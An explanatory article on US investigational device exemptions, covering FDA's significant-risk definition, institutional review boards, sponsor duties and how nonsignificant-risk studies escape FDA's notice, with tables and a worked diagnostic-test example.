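# Investigational device exemptions and significant-risk determinations

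## How the United States controls the testing of unapproved medical devices

An investigational device exemption (IDE) is permission under United States law to use an unapproved medical device on people in a study of its safety or effectiveness. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates drugs and medical devices, reviews the plans for some of these studies before they start. Others need only the approval of an ethics committee, and FDA usually doesn't learn of them. The type of review depends on a judgment about risk, which the company or researcher responsible for the study makes first.

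### Devices, classes and routes to market

The legal definition of a medical device, set out in FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions About Medical Devices* (2006), covers any instrument, machine, implant, laboratory reagent or similar article meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. It excludes products that work mainly through chemical action in the body or through metabolism, as most drugs do. Wheelchairs, sutures, pacemakers, surgical lasers, pregnancy tests and magnetic resonance scanners are all devices. Some software is also a device, according to Stanford University's *Research with Medical Devices*, a guide for the university's researchers.

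In the *Medical Device Amendments of 1976*, Congress created three classes of medical device and told the government to sort every device into one of them, based on how much control the device needs before the public can reasonably rely on it. FDA has sorted about 1,700 generic types of device this way, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*.

Class I devices, such as elastic bandages and examination gloves, need only general controls, which require the manufacturer to register with FDA, list its products, follow good manufacturing practice and label the product properly. Class II devices, such as infusion pumps and powered wheelchairs, must also meet special controls, for example a performance standard or extra labeling. Class III includes replacement heart valves, silicone gel-filled breast implants and other devices for which FDA lacks the information to rely on general and special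 controls. Under the 1976 criteria, a Class III device must also either serve an important purpose, such as sustaining life, or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. In *How is My Medical Device Classified?*, a set of FDA training slides, Piermatteo reports that 35% of devices are in Class I, 53% in Class II and 9% in Class III, with the rest unclassified.

A device's class largely determines how it reaches the market. Most Class I devices can be sold without a prior submission. For most other Class I and II devices, the manufacturer files a premarket notification, called a 510(k) after its section in the statute, showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. FDA does not require clinical data for most 510(k)s. Class III devices go through premarket approval, which is much more demanding because the manufacturer must supply enough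 valid scientific evidence to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. FDA uses the De Novo process to place a novel device in Class I or II when it would otherwise fall into Class III.

### Why a study needs an exemption

Congress assigned any device that was not on the market before May 28, 1976 to Class III, unless it is substantially equivalent to an existing type in a lower class or FDA moves it down. A new Class III device needs premarket approval before its maker can lawfully ship it. Approval normally depends on results from patients, which the maker cannot get without shipping the device to the hospitals that will try it.

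Section 520(g) of the 1976 law directs the government to write rules exempting a device from the ordinary requirements while qualified experts investigate it. FDA issued those rules in January 1980, and they are now in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Investigational Device Exemptions* (1980). A sponsor with an exemption may ship the device for the study without premarket approval or a 510(k). According to FDA's *Investigational Device Exemption (IDE)*, the sponsor also need not register its factory, list the product, or follow most of the manufacturing rules, though it must still follow those on design controls. Subjects must give informed consent, and the label must carry a warning that the device is investigational. The sponsor may not promote the device or charge more than is needed to recover its costs.

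Congress gave the section two competing aims: to protect public health and safety while respecting ethical standards, and "to maintain optimum freedom for scientific investigators." In the original text, Congress tried to serve both by dividing the work of review between local committees and the government. An applicant had to submit its plan for testing on people to a local review committee at the place where the testing would happen. The government received a summary of the plan, or the full plan if no such committee existed or the government found its review inadequate. An application counted as approved after 30 days unless the government rejected it sooner, and the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use* keeps that deadline today.

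FDA wrote the "significant risk" category into its 1980 rule, relying on a provision that lets the conditions for an exemption vary with factors such as the scope of a study and the number of its subjects. The phrase does not appear in section 520(g), in either the 1976 or the current text.

### Sponsors, investigators, review boards and FDA

The sponsor initiates a study, takes responsibility for it and normally pays for it. The sponsor is often the manufacturer, but it can also be a university, a hospital or a single physician. FDA notes that most clinical studies of devices aim to support an application for premarket approval, so a commercial sponsor generally wants usable data quickly and at a reasonable cost. That gives it a reason to prefer the category of study that does not require an application to FDA. But a company that will later ask FDA to approve its product also benefits from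 agreeing on the study's design with the agency early.

The investigator is the clinician or researcher who conducts the study and directs the use of the device on subjects. Sponsors choose the investigators and commonly pay them or their employers. FDA requires disclosure of these payments because they affect how far it can trust the data. Many investigators also hope for publications, or for early access to a treatment they believe in. A physician who both initiates and conducts a study is a sponsor-investigator and has the duties of both roles, including making the first judgment of the study's risk.

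An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on people before it begins and review it as it continues. The Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) traces these boards to a 1974 law. Congress passed it after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the U.S. Public Health Service followed African American men with syphilis for decades without offering them penicillin.

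The Code of Federal Regulations' *Institutional Review Boards* (1981) sets out FDA's modest requirements for membership. A board needs at least five members of varying backgrounds, who cannot all belong to one profession. At least one must have mainly scientific concerns and at least one mainly nonscientific ones. One member must have no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer questions about it but may not take part in the review. Except in expedited reviews, a majority of the members must attend, including a nonscientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favor. The board as a whole must be competent to review the research it receives, but the rule does not require it to include an engineer or other device expert. The board can invite such an expert to advise without a vote.

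Most review boards belong to universities, and many others to hospitals. The institution chooses the members, who are often colleagues of the investigators whose work they review. Members may know the investigator's record and the clinic where the study will run, but they also work for an institution that gains money and standing from research, which gives them a motive to approve studies. An independent board has no affiliation with any organization that conducts or sponsors studies, and it can review a study for many hospitals at once. It is typically a business that earns its income from reviews, so it also has a motive to approve studies. GAO reports that some policymakers worry that the profit motive leads certain independent boards to put the volume of reviews ahead of the protection of subjects.

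Independent boards' share of the investigational drug research in FDA's records rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, while mergers, some backed by private equity, reduced the number of such boards. GAO drew those percentages from a database of drug and biologic studies, so they indicate the direction of the market but do not measure who reviews device studies. Congress removed one restriction on outside review of device studies in 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act ended the 1976 law's requirement for a "local" committee, according to the trade association AdvaMed's *Investigational Device Exemptions* (2021).

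In *Protection of Human Subjects; Standards for Institutional Review Boards for Clinical Investigations* (1981), the notice that introduced the membership rules, FDA left the parties to decide who should pay for a board's work and accepted that a sponsor might cover administrative costs. It estimated that a review cost about $100. It also noted that boards usually had no direct contact with sponsors, so the investigator passed information between them. A board therefore often judges a device from documents that the sponsor wrote and the investigator delivered.

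Congress funds FDA, which has also charged manufacturers for reviewing premarket notifications and approvals since October 2002, according to an archived version of FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*. When a sponsor submits a study, FDA asks for reason to believe that the expected benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge together outweigh the risks, according to the agency's *IDE Application*. FDA may not refuse an exemption merely because the study might fail to support a later marketing application, and Congress has since written that limit into section 520(g).

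### The three categories of study

FDA's rules divide device studies into three categories. The examples below come mainly from FDA's *IDE Approval Process*.

| Category | What belongs in it | Examples | Approval needed before the study starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant-risk | Studies with a potential for serious risk to a subject's health, safety or welfare | Pacemakers, orthopedic implants, shunts that drain fluid from the brain | FDA and an IRB |
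| Nonsignificant-risk | Regulated studies that do not meet the significant-risk definition | Most daily-wear contact lenses, ultrasonic dental scalers, Foley (urinary) catheters | An IRB only |
| Exempt | Studies outside most of the IDE rules | A marketed device in its labeled use; a noninvasive diagnostic test, if an established method confirms the diagnosis | None under the IDE rules, though an IRB may still have to review the study |

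Whether FDA reviews a study depends on the study's risk category, which the sponsor proposes. A sponsor that considers its study nonsignificant-risk briefly explains why to the IRB. If the IRB agrees and approves the study, work can begin once the sponsor meets a shorter list of duties, known as the abbreviated requirements. If the IRB disagrees, the sponsor must apply to FDA. The law requires an application before any exemption, so FDA's rule treats a study under the abbreviated requirements as having an approved application, although nobody filed one.

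FDA makes the final decision on whether a device study poses significant risk. A sponsor or a review board can ask it for a determination, and FDA can also tell a sponsor on its own initiative that a study needs an application. It can do the latter only if it knows the study exists, and FDA has acknowledged that "in most cases" it is not aware of nonsignificant-risk studies.

These risk categories are separate from the three device classes. FDA assigns a class to a type of device, which governs how it may be sold, whereas the risk category governs how a single study may proceed. For example, a wholly new sensor that rests on the skin is in Class III by default, yet a short study of it might well be nonsignificant-risk. An infusion pump is a Class II device, but a trial that used one to deliver a drug into the brain could put subjects in serious danger and need FDA's approval. Implantation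 alone does not make a device significant-risk either, since Stanford University includes conventional implanted ports for reaching a vein among its examples of nonsignificant-risk devices.

### Two ways to get the category wrong

A sponsor and a review board can misclassify a significant-risk study as nonsignificant risk. Subjects then face a serious risk that FDA has not examined, and the agency has little record of the study unless something goes wrong or an inspector comes across it. As a result, no one knows how often this happens, and the available evidence is indirect. In an undercover test that GAO reported in 2009, one of three independent boards approved a study of a device that GAO had made up. Audits and inspections show how boards work in general, but GAO found in 2023 that federal agencies had never assessed how well the boards' reviews protect subjects. FDA has also discovered,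 after the fact, individual studies that should have had its approval. These cases show that the error occurs, but they cannot be used to estimate how often, because they include only the studies that were discovered.

The opposite error is to classify a low-risk study as significant-risk. The sponsor then prepares a full application and waits for an answer, and subjects gain little from the extra scrutiny. FDA can correct this error because it receives the application. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Investigational Medical Devices* explains that FDA will return an application it considers nonsignificant-risk and recommend that the sponsor take the study to an IRB on that basis. However, researchers who expect a long review may shrink a study or drop it before applying, and no agency records the studies they never propose. Evidence of the burden of overclassification comes largely from researchers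 who develop diagnostic tests and medical software, who have described the time and money they spent on the question of classification.

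## The test for significant risk and who applies it

FDA defines a significant-risk device in section 812.3(m) of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The definition has four parts, which lawyers call limbs, and an investigational device meets it by falling under any one of them:

- Implants: the sponsor intends the device as an implant, and it presents "a potential for serious risk to the health, safety, or welfare of a subject."
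- Life support: someone purports or represents that the device is for supporting or sustaining human life, and it presents the same potential for serious risk.
- Important medical uses: the device has a use of substantial importance in diagnosing, curing, mitigating or treating disease, or in otherwise preventing impairment of health, and it presents the same potential.
- The catch-all: the device otherwise presents such a potential.

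### Why the definition has more than one limb

Every limb requires a potential for serious risk, and the catch-all requires nothing more. An implant that could seriously harm a subject would therefore be significant-risk even if the definition never mentioned implants. In symbols, let P stand for the potential for serious risk, and let I, L and D stand for an implant, a life-supporting use and an important use in diagnosis or treatment. The definition is then

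(I and P) or (L and P) or (D and P) or P,

which is logically equivalent to P alone. The word "otherwise" might confine the catch-all to devices that the more specific limbs leave out, but the four together would still cover exactly the devices with P. FDA could delete the three specific limbs without moving a single study from one category to another.

Those categories are still a useful guide to how serious harm occurs. An implant stays in the body, so a defect can keep causing damage, and removing the device may take another operation. FDA defines an implant as a device placed in a surgically or naturally formed body cavity and meant to stay there for at least 30 days. It may treat devices with shorter stays as implants if public health requires it. The 30-day line matters less than it seems, because a device meant to stay for 20 days is significant-risk under the catch-all if it could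 seriously injure someone.

A patient on life support can die if the device fails, even if the device never damages the body directly. This part of the definition covers devices "purported or represented" to sustain life, so whether it applies depends on what people claim for the device. A sponsor who claims that a device sustains life cannot avoid this part of the definition by arguing that the device might not work, because a device that does not work endangers the patients who rely on it.

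By including diagnosis among the important medical uses in its definition of significant risk, FDA signals that a device can put a subject at serious risk through the decisions people base on it, as well as through direct injuries such as burns, infections and punctured arteries. A blood test, for example, can lead a doctor to withhold a treatment that the patient needs.

Each specific limb joins its two conditions with "and," so a device must meet both to count as significant-risk under that limb. The wording therefore does not support a presumption that an implant, for example, is significant-risk unless the sponsor shows otherwise. A review board may still sensibly look harder at a type of device named in a specific limb, but the type alone does not determine whether the device is significant-risk.

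### What the definition leaves open

The definition refers to a potential for serious risk but sets no minimum probability. Taken literally, it would cover almost every device. A daily-wear contact lens, for example, can in rare cases lead to an infection that damages a person's sight, yet FDA puts most such lenses in the nonsignificant-risk category. The agency evidently disregards some unlikely harms, but neither the rule nor FDA's published answers to common questions state how unlikely they must be.

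The rule also sets no threshold of severity. FDA does not define "serious" in it, although the word appears again in the definition of the adverse effects that sponsors must report. Some boards have set their own thresholds. *Significant vs. Non-Significant Risk Devices*, a page for researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), counts a device as significant-risk if the potential harm could be life-threatening, could permanently impair a bodily function or damage a bodily structure, or might require medical or surgical treatment to prevent such permanent harm. This test is workable, but UCSF describes these harms as "included among" those that qualify, so a board there could find that a lesser or temporary harm is serious too. The test also covers only severity, so the board must decide how likely the harm must be.

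"Welfare" has no definition either. It presumably covers more than health and safety, or FDA would not have needed to add it. A board could reasonably ask whether it includes severe distress after a false diagnosis, or the loss of a job after a confidential result is disclosed.

Under the rule, the subject whose risk counts may be healthy or ill, and may be a control who never receives the device or someone who only provides a specimen for use in it. The definition refers to risk to "a subject," in the singular, so a board cannot dismiss a serious danger to a few participants just because the average participant is safe.

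The rule's wording is open enough that FDA has applied it to technologies nobody had thought of when the agency wrote it. But that openness also means two careful boards can study the same protocol and reach opposite answers without either misreading the rule. In borderline cases, the only way to establish that a board chose the wrong category is to ask FDA, whose answer is also a judgment.

### FDA's guidance and its principles

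FDA explains how to apply the definition in a short guidance document, *Significant Risk and Nonsignificant Risk Medical Device Studies* (2006). According to *Revolution by Phases*, an article in the device-industry trade magazine MD+DI, the agency first issued guidance on the subject in June 1986 and updated it in 1994. FDA issued another version in September 1998 and replaced it in January 2006, updating the examples and clarifying what boards must do. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2006), FDA classed the new version as "level 2" guidance and put it into effect immediately, without first inviting public comment.

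FDA has not revised the guidance since January 2006. Its website still listed that version as final in February 2026, and the agency referred sponsors to it in *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025). The definition of a significant-risk device is the same in the July 2026 text of the rule as in the 2020 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. The guidance does not bind FDA or anyone else, but institutional review boards rely on it heavily because the rule offers so little help.

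The category depends on how a study would use a device, not on the device alone. In FDA's example, most studies of daily-wear contact lenses are nonsignificant-risk, while a study of an extended-wear lens is significant-risk. UCSF explains that wearing a lens continuously for 30 days can cause injuries that doctors do not normally see with daily wear. The two studies could use lenses of the same material and shape and still fall into different categories because of the wearing schedule alone. The word "normally" also suggests that frequency matters to FDA, although the definition gives no figure.

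The assessment of risk also includes procedures that a study adds. Duke University Health System's *Significant Risk or Non-Significant Risk Device Determinations by the DUHS IRB* (2024), the policy of the review board for Duke's hospitals, requires the board to consider the harm that any extra procedure could do, along with the harm from the device. Suppose a company wants to test a thin sensor pad that rests against the spine. The pad delivers no current and is made of a material surgeons have used for years, so it may do little harm by itself. But if a surgeon must open the patient's back solely to place it, the study exposes the patient to anesthesia, infection and possible nerve damage, and the board should treat the pad as a significant-risk device. Placing the same pad on the skin would avoid the surgery and most of the risk.

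The case is harder when the patient is having spinal surgery anyway. The study then adds only the time it takes to place the pad and any effect the pad might have on the surrounding tissue. A board has to separate the procedures that are part of the patient's ordinary care from those done for the research, and it may need a surgeon's advice to do so.

FDA does not allow a similar subtraction for the device itself. The board considers how much harm the device could do, not how much more harm it could do than the alternative. FDA gives the example of a modified version of a pacemaker already on the market. The modified model may be safer than the existing one, or only slightly riskier, and a patient who stayed out of the study would probably receive the existing model. The study is still significant-risk because any pacemaker could seriously harm the person who depends on it.

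There is a good argument for this approach. A sponsor usually believes its new design is an improvement. If that expected improvement could lower the study's category, the sponsor would avoid FDA's review by assuming the result the study was meant to test. Small changes to an implant can also have effects its designers did not foresee. But the absolute test sends FDA some studies in which subjects face no more danger than in ordinary treatment. The agency then spends time on modest changes to familiar products, and patients may wait longer for a better version.

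The difference between the new and the old pacemaker matters later, when the board decides whether to approve the study. UCSF describes two separate decisions with different criteria. The board first decides whether the study is significant-risk. It then decides whether the study is acceptable, and here it can weigh the risk against the benefit to patients and the value of the knowledge. Deciding on risk first prevents the common error of calling a study nonsignificant-risk because its benefits are so large. A trial of a new heart valve might offer dying patients their best chance, and the board might be right to approve it, but FDA must still review it because the valve could kill them.

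A nonsignificant-risk finding does not amount to approval. An institutional review board can still reject the study if its design is too poor to produce useful knowledge.

### Nonsignificant risk and minimal risk

Boards also use a separate standard called "minimal risk," which helps determine whether a study can go through expedited review, in which the full board does not have to meet. Duke University Health System warns its board members and staff not to confuse it with significant risk. It says that a significant-risk study always involves more than minimal risk, and that a nonsignificant-risk study may also do so, for instance if some part of the research unrelated to the device carries its own risk.

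Some studies therefore pose risks that are more than minimal but not serious. A board that equates "nonsignificant" with "minimal" could mishandle these studies. It might use expedited review for a study that the full board should have discussed. Or it might see that the risk is more than minimal, conclude that the study must be significant-risk, and send the sponsor to FDA unnecessarily.

Duke makes all its nonsignificant-risk findings at a convened meeting of the full board. If the members also find that the study involves only minimal risk, they can vote to use the expedited procedure for the next year's review, as long as the risk has not changed by then.

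### The lists of examples

FDA's guidance includes lists of devices in each category, which FDA updated in 2006. UCSF highlights significant-risk examples for researchers, such as artificial skin, bronchial tubes, stents for blood vessels, and "interactive" dressings for wounds and burns. It also mentions low-power lasers for treating pain as a nonsignificant-risk example.

Whether a device sits inside or outside the body does not determine its category on the lists. A burn dressing lies on the surface but is significant-risk, because a patient with severe burns can die of infection or fluid loss if it fails. A conventional implanted port, a small chamber under the skin that lets nurses reach a vein repeatedly, may remain in place for months and so meets FDA's definition of an implant. It requires minor surgery and can become infected, but it is classed as nonsignificant-risk.

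This is hard to square with a strict reading of the test. An infection that starts at a port can spread to the blood, which nearly all doctors would call serious. The most likely explanation is that long experience has made the risks of conventional ports familiar and manageable. If so, FDA is in practice considering how likely a harm is and how well doctors can control it. The word "conventional" then matters a great deal, because a port with a new coating, or one that delivers drugs to a different part of the body, lacks the track record that justified putting conventional ports on the list.

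Pacemakers are an example of a significant-risk device, even though doctors have long experience with them, as they do with ports. The difference seems to be how much the patient depends on the device. If a port fails, a nurse can usually put a line into another vein, but a patient whose pacemaker stops may die within minutes. FDA has not set out this reasoning in the rule, so a board has to infer it by comparing the examples.

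A list of device names is also a poor fit for a test that depends on how a device is used. A low-power laser, for example, may be harmless on a sore knee but dangerous near an eye. The lists therefore work best as a starting point for a board, which then reads the protocol. Duke University Health System recommends them as something that "may be helpful." They are less helpful for devices invented since 2006, because a device's absence from both lists does not indicate its category.

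### An invented example: one test, several categories

In a hypothetical example, a company has developed a blood test to predict which patients will respond to a certain drug. It plans a study of 200 patients with a serious illness, of whom 40 would respond to the drug if they took it. The test misses 15% of responders, so it identifies 34 of the 40 and wrongly indicates that the other 6 would not benefit.

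If the test result decides treatment, patients with a positive result get the drug and the rest get something else. The 6 responders whom the test missed would not get an effective drug, and because their illness is serious, they may deteriorate or die. This risk comes entirely from how doctors use the result, since the blood draw itself is trivial. The study presents a potential for serious risk in a use of substantial importance in treating disease, so it is significant-risk and needs FDA's approval.

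Now suppose that the laboratory records the result and nobody treating the patients sees it. Doctors choose treatments as they would have done without the study, and the researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. The test still misses 6 responders, but none of them loses anything as a result. The study is not significant-risk, and it may be exempt from most of the IDE rules altogether. FDA exempts a study of a diagnostic device if the sponsor labels the device properly and four conditions hold:

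- The testing is noninvasive, a term that in these rules includes an ordinary blood draw.
- It does not require an invasive method of sampling that presents significant risk.
- It does not by design or intention introduce energy into the subject.
- Nobody uses it for diagnosis unless an established method confirms the result.

A third design lets doctors use the new test's result but has them confirm it with an established test. If they confirm only positive results, the 6 people whom the new test wrongly ruled out still lose the drug. Confirming negative results too would protect those people, but only if the established test is good enough to identify them.

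The seriousness of the illness can also change the risk category. If the drug treats a mild rash, and doctors can switch a patient to it after a week without improvement, then 6 people have the rash for an extra week. A board could reasonably find that study nonsignificant-risk even though the test result decides treatment. The sampling method matters too. If the test needed lung tissue instead of blood, and a surgeon removed the tissue only for the research, the study could be significant-risk even if nobody acted on the result.

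The 6 patients make up 3% of the participants. If the test missed only 1% of responders, the expected number would fall to 0.4, and most studies of this size would harm nobody. The rule does not specify whether that is low enough for the risk not to count as significant. The 15% is also only the company's estimate, and the study is presumably meant in part to measure the true figure. If the test missed 30%, 12 people would lose the drug.

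Losing a treatment is also a harm only by comparison with something. If all 200 patients would have received the drug outside the study, taking part deprives those 6 people of an effective treatment. If none of them would have received it, the 6 are no worse off and 34 others gain. Under the pacemaker example, a board may not subtract the risks of the usual alternative, but with a diagnostic test it cannot describe the harm until it has chosen an alternative to compare with. FDA's absolute test is therefore easier to apply to devices that injure people directly than to devices that harm them through misleading results.

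### From the sponsor's proposal to FDA's decision

The sponsor has usually proposed an answer before the board begins its analysis. The next step depends on whether the board agrees and whether anyone asks FDA.

| What happens | Who starts it | Result | Does FDA learn of the study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor judges its study significant-risk | Sponsor | The sponsor applies to FDA and also needs IRB approval | Yes |
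| The sponsor proposes nonsignificant-risk and the IRB agrees | Sponsor | The study may start once the IRB approves it and the sponsor meets the abbreviated requirements | Usually not |
| The sponsor proposes nonsignificant-risk and the IRB disagrees | IRB | The study may not start without an application to FDA | Yes, the sponsor must report the disagreement |
| Someone asks FDA for a determination | Sponsor, investigator or IRB | FDA classes the study as exempt, nonsignificant-risk or significant-risk | Yes |
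| FDA requires an application on its own initiative | FDA | The sponsor must apply | It must already know of the study |

The sponsor first checks whether its study is exempt. An exempt study needs no risk determination. Some studies need an application regardless of risk, including emergency research that enrolls patients without informed consent.

FDA sets no minimum length or standard of evidence for the brief explanation that must accompany a nonsignificant-risk proposal. By contrast, an application to FDA must include a report of all earlier clinical, animal and laboratory tests of the device, with copies of any unfavorable findings, published or not. A board reviewing a nonsignificant-risk proposal may see much less. It can demand more, and under the rule the sponsor must then supply accurate and complete information on any aspect of the study. But the board has to know what to ask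 for, and the sponsor knows the device much better.

The board then decides for itself whether the study poses a significant risk. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, FDA advises boards to consider the sponsor's explanation, compare the study with the definition of significant risk, and look at the procedures in the protocol as well as the device. A board can skip this step if FDA has already classified the study. Otherwise it must review the sponsor's determination, even if nobody has questioned it.

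If the board agrees with the sponsor that a study is nonsignificant risk and approves it, nobody has to tell FDA. Duke University Health System calls the board FDA's "surrogate" for these studies because it does the initial and continuing review that the agency does not.

If the board disagrees with the sponsor and finds the risk significant, section 812.66 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires it to notify the investigator and, where appropriate, the sponsor. The study may not begin until the sponsor has applied to FDA and the agency has either approved the application or let 30 days pass without objecting. The sponsor must also report the board's finding to FDA within five working days of learning of it. UCSF reminds its researchers that this duty applies whether or not the study takes place at the university, so a sponsor cannot avoid the report by withdrawing its proposal.

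The duty to report gives only partial protection against a sponsor taking a rejected proposal to a more lenient board. A sponsor must notify FDA and every other reviewing board when a board withdraws its approval of a study, but need only notify FDA when a board finds that a device is significant-risk. A second board could therefore consider the same study without knowing that the first had found the device to be significant-risk. To address this, UCSF asks researchers to disclose whether FDA or any other board has classified the device. Boards that do not ask depend on the sponsor to volunteer the information, or on FDA to read the report and intervene.

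Duke handles disagreement differently. If its board doubts that a study is nonsignificant-risk, it tells the researchers to get an answer from FDA instead of making a definitive significant-risk finding itself. The researchers can either request a determination or file an application, and a university office helps them do it. This sends the question to the agency that has the most expertise and makes the final decision. It may also mean that the five-day report is never due, because the rule requires it only after a board makes a determination. If the researchers then abandoned the study at Duke, FDA might not learn of the board's doubts.

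A sponsor, investigator or board can ask FDA to classify a study at any time before it starts. The request goes through the agency's Q-Submission program, which handles questions about planned device studies and marketing applications. According to FDA, the request should include the study's protocol. The agency aims to reply within 90 days with a formal letter, which the sponsor can share with every board involved.

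FDA has 30 days to act on a full application but gives itself 90 to decide whether the sponsor needs to file one. A sponsor with its documents in order might therefore get a faster answer by applying, since FDA also determines the risk category when it receives an application. However, preparing an application takes far more work than sending a protocol with a request for a determination, and smaller research groups may not have the staff. FDA estimates that preparing a Q-Submission, the program used for these requests, takes 137 hours on average, but that figure covers every kind of submission in the program, and a request for a risk determination is probably among the simpler ones.

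Sponsors and review boards don't have to ask FDA whether a study poses significant risk. A sponsor that expects its board to agree can save three months by not asking, and a board that feels confident has no reason to delay its colleagues' research. Yet some sponsors do consult FDA about studies they consider nonsignificant-risk. MD+DI advised companies to go over such protocols with the agency even though they had no application to file. FDA likewise suggests that sponsors consider sending it the full protocol of a nonsignificant-risk study, particularly one that raises unusual scientific or regulatory questions. Because these requests are voluntary, they are likely to come from sponsors who already want to deal with FDA, and less likely to come from those who have misjudged a risk without realizing it.

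FDA makes the final decision and can overrule the board in either direction. If a board has accepted a study as nonsignificant-risk and FDA disagrees, the agency notifies the sponsor that it must submit an application, and the rule no longer treats the study as approved. If FDA instead finds that a study is nonsignificant-risk after a board has called it significant-risk, the sponsor no longer needs an application but still needs the board's approval. UCSF notes that the board must then decide whether to let the study go ahead at its institution as a nonsignificant-risk study. The board can still require changes or refuse.

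## What each classification requires and what the regulator sees

The sponsor of a significant-risk study must send FDA a full account of the device and keep reporting to the agency until the study ends. The sponsor of a nonsignificant-risk study has many of the same duties toward subjects, but sends nearly all the paperwork to the review board or keeps it on file. The Code of Federal Regulations lists both sets of duties.

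| Duty | Significant-risk study | Nonsignificant-risk study |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Full application to FDA | Brief explanation to the IRB |
| Label | Investigational warning and known hazards | Same |
| Informed consent | Required from subjects | Same |
| Investigators | Must be qualified, sign an agreement and receive the study plan and earlier test results | Not on the abbreviated list |
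| Monitoring | Sponsor must correct or remove investigators who break the rules, and evaluate unexpected harm | Same |
| Changes to the study | FDA approves them or receives a report | IRB only |
| Unanticipated adverse device effects | Report to FDA, IRBs and investigators within 10 working days | Same |
| List of investigators | To FDA every six months | Sponsor keeps it on file |
| Progress reports | To FDA and IRBs at least yearly | To IRBs at least yearly |
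| Final report | To FDA, IRBs and investigators within six months | To IRBs within six months |
| Investigator's records | Consent, case histories, device use, departures from the protocol | Consent documents |
| Promotion or profit | Prohibited | Same |

### The application and FDA's answer

The core of an IDE application is the investigational plan. It contains the protocol, an analysis showing that the study is scientifically sound, and a risk analysis covering every added risk to subjects and how the sponsor will reduce it. The sponsor also describes the device's important parts, any changes it expects to make during the study, and its monitoring procedures. The application also includes the results of earlier testing, the labels, the consent forms, the review boards' decisions, and enough detail about manufacturing for a knowledgeable reader to judge the quality control. A sponsor that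 intends to charge for the device must state the price and explain why the sale doesn't amount to commercializing it.

FDA can approve the application, approve it with conditions or disapprove it. An approval with conditions lets the sponsor start the study while it settles the remaining points. FDA can disapprove a study if the application is untrue or incomplete, if the sponsor fails to answer questions in time, if consent is inadequate or if the science is unsound. It can also disapprove a study if it has reason to believe that the risks outweigh the benefits or that the device is ineffective. FDA must explain a disapproval in full, and the sponsor can ask for a hearing. The agency can later withdraw an approval on the same grounds. It normally offers a hearing first, but can act at once if continuing the study would create an unreasonable risk to public health.

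FDA will not disclose that an exemption exists until it approves the device for sale, unless the exemption is already public. A review board that wants to know whether FDA has examined a similar study generally has to ask the sponsor.

### Changes after a study begins

Sponsors often change a device or protocol once a study is under way. Congress amended the law in 1997 to let them make some changes without waiting for FDA. The rule that followed, FDA's *Medical Devices; Investigational Device Exemptions* (1998), distinguishes changes by their likely effect:

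- The sponsor needs FDA's approval of a supplement before it makes a significant change to the device's design or basic principles of operation. The same applies to a protocol change that affects the validity of the data, the balance of risk and benefit, the scientific soundness of the plan, or subjects' rights, safety or welfare.
- The sponsor can make smaller changes to the device or protocol first and notify FDA within five working days.
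- Minor changes to matters such as monitoring procedures, labels or consent materials can wait for the annual report.

An investigator may also depart from the plan to protect a subject in an emergency, and the sponsor then reports the departure to FDA within five working days.

The sponsor decides which of these rules applies, so even the significant-risk path relies on the sponsor's own classification. On this path, though, FDA can check the decision soon afterward. A sponsor that uses the five-day notice must have "credible information" to support its choice, such as test data or published research, and must summarize it in the notice. A sponsor also cannot avoid a supplement by arguing that a change makes the device safer. FDA rejected that argument in 1998 because manufacturers believe this about most changes they make, which is much the same reason for ignoring the expected improvement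 in a modified pacemaker.

The abbreviated requirements for nonsignificant-risk studies do not include supplements or five-day notices, so FDA learns of a change only if it leads to some other report. A contact lens study that moved from daily to extended wear would become significant-risk, but FDA would find out only if the sponsor or the board recognized the difference and acted on it.

### What remains for nonsignificant-risk and exempt studies

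Under the abbreviated requirements, a sponsor that concludes an unexpected harm presents an unreasonable risk to subjects must still stop the affected part of the study within five working days of that conclusion, and no later than 15 working days after first hearing of the harm. The sponsor cannot resume that part without approval from both the board and FDA, even though the study did not need FDA's approval to begin.

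In a nonsignificant-risk study, the IDE rules require the investigator to keep only the documents on consent, while the investigator in a significant-risk study must also document each subject's medical history, every use of the device and the reason for each departure from the protocol. Hospitals keep medical records for other reasons, but an FDA inspector might still find it difficult to reconstruct what happened in a nonsignificant-risk study.

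The sponsor of a nonsignificant-risk study also keeps a short file in one place, ready for FDA to inspect and copy. It lists the device, its intended use, the aims of the study, the investigators and the review boards, and explains why the device is not significant-risk. FDA could begin to check the classification from this file alone, but the sponsor doesn't have to send it unless asked. The sponsor must keep the file for two years after the study ends or after it no longer needs the records for a marketing application, whichever is later.

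The only section of the IDE rules that still applies to exempt studies is the one that lets FDA disqualify investigators for repeated or deliberate violations. Separate rules on consent and board review may apply, and sponsors of exempt diagnostic tests must follow the labeling requirements in the diagnostic rules. FDA's *Investigational Device Exemptions (IDEs)*, a statement prepared for White House budget officials, describes April 2006 guidance under which the agency does not intend to object if an exempt diagnostic study uses leftover specimens without consent, as long as nobody can identify the people they came from. FDA estimates that 700 sponsors a year keep records for such studies, more than twice its estimate of the number of IDE applications.

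An exempt study needs no risk determination, so a sponsor that wrongly claims an exemption may avoid the board's check on the study's category. A board that reviews the study for other reasons could still notice the mistake.

### How FDA learns of a nonsignificant-risk study

FDA relies on the review board to oversee a nonsignificant-risk study and usually doesn't learn that the study exists. The agency's 1978 proposal included a notice to FDA, but the final rule left it out. Several events can still alert the agency to a study. FDA publishes no reliable count of these events, so the likelihoods below are judgments based on how each event works.

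| Event | How likely it is to reveal a study | When FDA learns |
|---|---|---|
| An IRB finds significant risk | Depends on the board disagreeing with the sponsor | Normally before the study starts, within five working days of the sponsor hearing |
| Someone asks FDA for a determination | Likely only for cautious or uncertain sponsors and boards | Before the study starts |
| An unanticipated adverse device effect | Low in small studies, and only if someone connects the harm to the device | Up to 20 working days after the investigator learns of it |
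| An investigator uses the device without consent | Low | Up to 10 working days after the use |
| An IRB withdraws its approval | Low | Up to 10 working days after the withdrawal |
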